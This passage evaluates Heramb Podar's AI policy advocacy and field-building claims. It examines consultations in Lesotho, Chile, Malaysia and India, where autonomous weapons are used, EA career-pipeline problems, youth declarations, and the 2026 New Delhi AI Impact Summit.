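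CAIDP's list only partly matches the countries in the post. It includes comments to Lesotho on 20 March 2025, on the second draft of its AI policy, and to India on 28 February. CAIDP names no authors for either, so Podar's part in them is unknown. Its only dated statement to the African Commission is from 2021, and it has no dated entries for Chile, Malaysia or Israel. CAIDP may not have listed everything, or Podar may have worked on some submissions with another group. Barnea Jaffa Lande's *AI Use in the Financial Sector* describes an Israeli consultation on AI in finance that is one possible match, but nothing connects Podar with it.

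### Whether they made a difference

Podar writes that a single well-argued submission can shape how a ministry sees AI risks. Lesotho is the best available test of this, but the timing there is not encouraging. At the start of March 2025, more than two weeks before CAIDP sent its comments, the government was already calling the policy "newly developed and validated" in *Lesotho's AI Vision Takes Center Stage at Ministerial Round Table* (2025). Officials may still have been open to changes, since CAIDP was commenting on a second draft. But South Africa Today reported that the UN Development Programme had supported the drafting, which would have given it much better access than an outside group.

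The final policy provides for an independent AI regulator, a policymaking body and an advisory committee, according to the OECD's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Implementation Plan* (2026). It also includes audits, bias mitigation and public participation. CAIDP would probably approve of these provisions, but so would UNESCO and most other advisers, so they are weak evidence of CAIDP's influence.

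CAIDP took part in Lesotho's consultation, but there is no good evidence that it changed the policy. Its influence would be clearer if the policy included a position that CAIDP pushes harder than others do. CAIDP campaigns for a ban on facial surveillance and for countries to ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The OECD's summary of the policy mentions neither, though a short summary could easily leave them out.

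CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* (2026) reported that officials held a five-day workshop in August 2026 on a national strategy to put the policy into practice. The strategy may offer a better opening, since it should contain more specific commitments, and comments on those could be easier to trace.

Podar's main evidence of neglect is that some consultations, which the post doesn't identify, drew fewer than 10 public submissions. A ministry that receives eight submissions can read them all carefully or ignore them all. Local groups may have stayed away because they expected to be ignored, or because officials had already heard them in private meetings. A single submission can also represent several groups. When the African Commission invited comments on the draft of its *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence*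 (2025), the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law responded jointly with four African organisations (ICNL, 2025).

The post also makes a smaller, more persuasive observation, that one country's policy document contained the mistaken assumption that only European countries could join the Council of Europe's AI treaty. An outsider who knows the treaty can correct this in a paragraph, officials have no reason to resist, and anyone can check whether the next draft fixes the error. Podar doesn't name the country or say whether it made the correction.

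Longer campaigns may have a better record. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, credits advocates in Brazil with success against a weak, self-regulatory approach that companies had lobbied for. CIVICUS has an interest in concluding that advocacy works. A national campaign also takes far more work than the "simple engagement and public comment" that Podar recommends.

### National rules as a fallback

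In the post, Podar worried that lobbying would weaken the EU's AI Act, and this partly came true. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. It gave late technical standards as one reason, so lobbying was not the only cause. CIVICUS reports that both the Commission and the European Parliament took steps to weaken safeguards. Podar was right that other countries shouldn't rely on the EU, although the Act's bans on certain uses of AI had already taken effect in February 2025.

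National laws face similar pressures. *Bill Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) records that Chile's government introduced a risk-based bill in May 2024. CADE's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the bill later went to the Senate without the original draft's independent advisory council and dedicated enforcement authority. Malaysia was at an earlier stage, and opened a consultation on its bill on 10 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). By then, anything Podar's team had sent to Malaysia was at least a year old.

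A law in Lesotho will do little to control a model that a company trains in California, but Podar's examples are mostly about how governments themselves use AI, such as for biometric surveillance, automated welfare decisions and predictive policing. Podar argues that the state is the most powerful actor in many Global South countries, and points to the records that officials used to identify victims in Rwanda in 1994 and to enforce apartheid in South Africa. Eleven African countries have together spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built AI surveillance systems, according to research cited in a Human Rights Foundation newsletter (HRF, 2026).

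However, the same government runs the consultation and buys the cameras, and public comments would not have restrained either of the regimes in Podar's examples. Consultations are more likely to help where officials lack time or expertise than where they intend to abuse the technology.

Malaysia's approach may complicate Podar's argument for local definitions of risk. The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia's discussions of AI risks would give special attention to citizens' rights and to moral and ethical considerations. He contrasted this with a more technical Western approach. Podar also thinks that foreign frameworks can miss local risks, but worries most about abuse by the state. The proposed Malaysian law would exempt matters of national security, and "moral considerations"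 could also justify limits on speech, depending on who interprets them.

### Where armies will use autonomous weapons

Podar uses autonomous weapons as the main example of a risk that depends on place. Podar argues that rich countries develop these weapons, but armies are more likely to use them in the Global South. According to the post, over 80 per cent of the past decade's conflicts occurred there, and more than 90 per cent of the countries with the worst conflict ratings from ACLED, a group that tracks political violence, are in the Global Majority.

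Those figures count wars or countries, so they are a poor guide to where armies use a particular weapon. Suppose nine small wars each involve 100 autonomous weapons and a tenth involves 10,000. The nine small wars would be 90 per cent of the wars but involve only about 8 per cent of the weapons.

The war in Ukraine looks a lot like the tenth. Ukraine alone made more than a million small drones in 2024, and constant jamming gives both sides a strong reason to add autonomy, because a drone that can steer itself can finish an attack after losing its radio link. Most of these drones still have a pilot who picks the target, so they don't meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. But Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. This European war has probably done more than any other to advance the technology.

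Podar's prediction could still prove right as the weapons get cheaper and spread. UN investigators reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which can attack without a link to an operator, pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. It is unclear whether any of the drones chose its own target. Countries that can't afford jammers or air defences would have less protection than Ukraine. That is a good reason to give them a say in the weapons talks, even if most of the fighting with these weapons has so far been in Europe.

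## Youth organising and field-building in India

Encode India's known public work consists of the weapons paper and the Global South report, which lists K. Surya Kailash as the only Indian member besides Podar. There seems to be no public record of the chapter holding an event, running a training course or making a submission to the Indian government. It may have done such things without writing them up, as student groups often do, but the present evidence isn't enough to credit Podar with them.

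Most of what Encode has published about its chapters describes the whole network. Encode Justice counted nearly 1,000 school and college students in more than 40 US states and 30 countries, and invited volunteers to launch their own chapters. With so few people spread over so many places, some chapters could easily have only one or two students. The preface to the Global South report also states a purpose rather than recording activity. Podar and colleagues use it to ask leaders to build partnerships and work out solutions together with the Global South.

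In June 2025, the Indian government asked the public to help shape the AI summit it would host the following February, in a notice on its participation website, MyGov (*Public Consultation*, 2025). The consultation closed on 30 June. Two days later, Podar published a post urging people to answer consultations, but didn't mention this one. Neither he nor Encode India seems to have published a response to the consultation.

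### Why newcomers struggle

Podar has written more about field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem. The main source is an undated forum note and the discussion under it. Podar writes of EA that "we as a movement do a terrible job" of telling newcomers how hard it might be to get a job in AI safety. Podar also thinks newcomers rely too much on EA's own material, which gives them unrealistic expectations and is unfair to them.

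Part of the trouble is the idea of neglectedness. EA recommends problems that few people work on, and students can easily take this to mean that jobs are plentiful. But a problem can lack both workers and paid jobs, because jobs depend on funders and on people senior enough to supervise. Another user added that EA gives a false impression of which training is useful. This hurts people most when they apply for AI safety jobs outside the movement, where they compete with candidates with much broader experience.

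### Podar's remedies

Podar wants organisations to publish their acceptance rates, and suggests wording such as "Only 10 out of 300 last year got selected". Podar also wants 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within EA, to be more open in its advice calls about how hard it is to get funding. At a rate of 10 in 300, someone who applied to ten programmes would have about a 29 per cent chance of at least one offer if each decision were independent. In practice they aren't, because an application that looks weak to one programme will often look weak to others. Even so, a student who saw the figure would have reason to make another plan.

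Low acceptance rates may put off the wrong people. In another comment, Podar regrets "saving my chance" instead of applying much earlier, and says talented people often feel they lack the right qualifications. Podar thinks cultures in the Global South in particular punish people for being uncertain. A student who already doubts their chances may read "10 out of 300" as a reason not to apply. Programmes could reduce this risk by also describing the people they accepted, including how many had been rejected before.

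Podar also wants EA to change how it judges its community builders, the organisers who run local groups and introduce people to the field. Podar thinks an organiser should get more credit when someone completes an internship and publishes a paper than when someone reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and enjoys a hackathon. Podar worries that the softer measures encourage newcomers to try to impress the organiser. An internship is better evidence because an outsider had to choose the person. But an organiser could still look good by recruiting students who would have published anyway. Finding out whether the organiser made a difference would require comparing these students with similar ones who had no such help.

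Aditya Raj, who founded AI Safety India, describes the group's work as community growth, research engagement and outreach. In April 2025 he invited applications from around the world for its first course on the fundamentals of safe AI. Encode India, by comparison, has two publications but no known training. On Podar's measure, it does fairly well for such a small chapter, although Podar was an author of both publications. AI Safety India's course can't be judged on that measure without knowing how many people finished it and what they did next.

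Podar also complains that people in EA talk a lot about finding opportunities and hardly at all about creating them, and suggests a guide or a support group for those who want to try. Elsewhere Podar advises newcomers to work on what interests them, including local problems, and complains that nearly everyone writing about AI policy has generative AI in mind. Podar's example of a neglected area is robotics, where money drawn in by the AI boom could speed up progress and create new risks. A student could write about robots in Indian warehouses without waiting for a fellowship, but would still need money for living expenses.

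For the more personal difficulties, Podar proposes pairing people early in their careers with people slightly further along. They could talk about money, how long their savings will last, and why an application failed. Podar built a circle of people like this within EA, and attributes it to some early opportunities and being comfortable approaching strangers. A pairing scheme would help people who had neither advantage, and it would cost little to try.

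Podar's last suggestion is to favour people with a record of social impact or of pursuing particular research over those who only seem to have high potential. Podar thinks this matters most outside EA's hubs. Someone in New York or Oxford may meet a useful contact at a local meetup, whereas a student in Roorkee has to find that person online or travel. Podar believes this is at least part of the reason lower- and middle-income countries lose more high-potential people.

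That is plausible, but Podar gives no figures, and money probably also matters. Months of unpaid work are harder on low-income families. A record of initiative is also easier to build with spare time and savings, so Podar's criterion could favour richer students. It would also select people who can manage without the network that the pairing scheme would provide, rather than those who need it.

Emigration may explain some of the loss. In the LessWrong thread *Has anyone on lesswrong thought about starting a SecureDrop server?*, one poster reports having met fewer than ten people in India who see a significant probability of extinction from AI by 2030, excluding those who "got convinced, got funding and then left". This count covers only one person's acquaintances and an unusually strong belief, so it is weak evidence of how many Indians work on AI safety. But if people often leave after getting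 funding, grants to individuals may help the field while taking out of India the slightly more experienced people Podar's pairing scheme would need.

### Whether the job market would fix itself

One user replied to Podar that hiring was hard but would probably change fast, because funders tend to back new organisations when there is both spare money and spare talent. Another expected organisations to grow slowly and painfully however much money they had. The first user answered that the growth would come from new organisations, and thought there were far too few training programmes. More training programmes would not help job seekers much, since a programme usually produces many more applicants than it employs.

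The same user thought newcomers were taking little risk, because technical skills learned for AI safety are useful elsewhere in the industry. The user conceded that this probably applied less, "if at all", to policy, governance, strategy and field-building. An employer who has never heard of AI safety can judge an engineer's working code more easily than a policy student's reports and contacts. Podar makes the related point that policy work has few objective results and so depends more on social standing and a network, which take a long time to build. If a student spends two years getting to know AI policy staff in Delhi, those contacts will be of little use in a job at a bank.

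The user also wanted EA to be slower to recommend AI safety careers to people at risk of financial hardship, since career guides are often written as if the reader can afford months of unemployment. That advice applies especially to policy students in poorer countries, the group Podar is worried about.

Nobody in the discussion gave hiring figures, and Podar offered "10 out of 300" only as sample wording. Raj's 2025 call for applicants shows that people were still creating training places, but not whether those places led to jobs. Testing the optimistic reply would require yearly numbers of paid posts and applicants, with policy and engineering counted separately. Until someone publishes those numbers, Podar's advice to warn newcomers is safer, because a student who gets a job after a needless warning loses less than one who trains for a job that doesn't exist.

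### Youth councils and youth declarations

In a comment on policy recommendations, Podar says that a "National Youth Council", a popular way of giving young people a voice, can be "a uniquely bad idea" if it has no mandate. Policymakers who used to ignore one youth group, usually an inactive one, would now ignore a council of inactive youth groups, while the person who proposed the council would believe they had achieved something. Even a modest mandate, such as requiring ministries to send the council their draft laws and answer its comments in writing, would make it harder to ignore.

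Encode's own declaration, *AI 2030*, had no mandate either. In it, Gandhi, Drago and colleagues (2024) asked world leaders to meet 22 goals by 2030. According to a news report on Encode's website, the authors were all 22 or younger, and their concerns included public trust, human rights, jobs and military conflict. Encode released the declaration in May 2024, shortly before the AI summit in Seoul. In the South China Morning Post's *Student AI activists at Encode Justice release 22 goals for 2030*, founder Sneha Revanur argued that leaders have a particular duty to the generation that will inherit the technology's effects. Audrey Tang, who had just left office as Taiwan's digital minister, endorsed the declaration, and CNN, *Time* and the *Washington Post* covered the campaign.

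Podar's objection partly applies to the declaration. Leaders could ignore it as easily as they could a council, and press coverage can give its authors the same false sense of a job well done. But a declaration doesn't tie active groups to inactive ones or take up their time with meetings, and well-known signatories may help with later lobbying. Encode doesn't seem to have been complacent. After the Paris summit nine months later, it called the event a missed opportunity and said leaders must be honest about the risks. It also sponsored California's SB 1047, which, unlike a declaration, legislators had to vote on.

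The objection applies more strongly to the Global South report. Podar and colleagues write in the preface that young people are the largest demographic group in the regions AI affects most, but the size of an age group doesn't authorise eight signatories to speak for it. They also propose a working group on development and a task force on human rights impact assessments without saying who would have to act on the findings. A government could set up both and ignore them, which is what Podar expects to happen to a youth council.

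### India's guidelines and safety institute

Neither Podar nor Encode India seems to have published a signed piece on India's guidelines, safety institute or summit, so their views on all three are unknown. India is still a good place to test Podar's more general claims.

The IT ministry published its AI governance guidelines in November 2025. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, lists seven principles, which the drafting committee calls sutras. The most distinctive, "innovation over restraint", puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The committee thought existing laws could deal with many AI risks. It recommended a governance group and an expert committee in the short term, a working national database of AI incidents and any necessary amendments to existing laws in the medium term, and new laws only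 in the long term. Podar expects governments to take a similar sequence of small steps.

India's AI governance guidelines are not binding. India had no AI regulator and no AI-specific regulatory powers, according to a table in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), though it had binding rules on labelling and removing synthetic content. Malhotra argues in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work* that people harmed by AI are unlikely to get meaningful redress because the guidelines lack detail. Podar had remarked that national strategies rarely mention existential risk, but the Indian committee at least lists loss of control over AI systems as a risk and recommends mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors.

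India's safety institute has an advisory role. The committee wants it to do research, draft standards and testing methods, and guide regulators and industry. If it found a serious fault in a model, it would have to persuade somebody else to act. Podar's question about what happens after a failed audit therefore has no clear answer in India either.

The government has committed far more resources to building AI. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about 104 billion rupees and, according to the Press Information Bureau, has brought more than 38,000 graphics processors into a subsidised computing scheme. India is also supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. These 13,500 students are far more than any youth chapter could train, and if even a small share of them worked on safety, they would be a big addition to the field in India. The bureau's summary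 doesn't include the number who study safety.

### Whether the New Delhi summit sidelined safety

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the series in the Global South. The Carnegie Endowment describes a gradual shift in the summits' focus, from existential risk at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 to AI's real-world impact at the New Delhi summit. Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) reports that many civil society groups left uneasy. Global Partners Digital was worried by the host's "visible cosiness" with technology companies it wanted as investors, and by those companies' growing use of the language of responsible AI, a danger Podar would call safety washing.

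In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) reject the charge that safety was sidelined. Balaraman Ravindran chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI and led the committee that drafted India's guidelines, so he was defending his own work. He estimates that more than 60 per cent of the events dealt with safety and related matters, but in the transcript he counts "access" and cross-border collaboration among those matters. The figure could therefore include a session on cheaper computing for start-ups, so it can't settle whether safety was sidelined.

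Ravindran's better argument is that a country hoping to use AI to improve basic health care and education should not open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". Few people would disagree if the risk were really one in a million, but he gives no reason for that number, and those who want summits to focus on existential risk think it is far higher.

The summit produced real but weak results on safety. Ravindran's group wrote a guidance note on the issues every national AI policy should address, and 22 countries endorsed it. He says almost none would have done so if it had been prescriptive. The group also planned the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tests and good practice for places with few resources, but it did not get enough money to develop new tests. AI companies made separate commitments to consider the Global South and report on how people use their models,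 but two declined to sign. In an earlier comment on the forum profile *Heramb Podar*, Podar identified a problem with agreements like the guidance note, writing that agreeing to build "safe, trustworthy, and human-centric AI" is like an open call for do-it-yourself definitions.

The summit did more to advance another of Podar's aims, which is to give the Global South a larger role in AI safety. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session on how developing countries could set standards together instead of adopting rules made by others. On 20 February, research and civil society organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab said at the launch that organisations in the Global South can spot risks in real use that laboratory tests miss,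 according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). Podar and colleagues had made much the same argument a year earlier, though nothing connects them with the network. The network could also reduce the isolation Podar describes if its members take on students who can't meet useful contacts at a local meetup.
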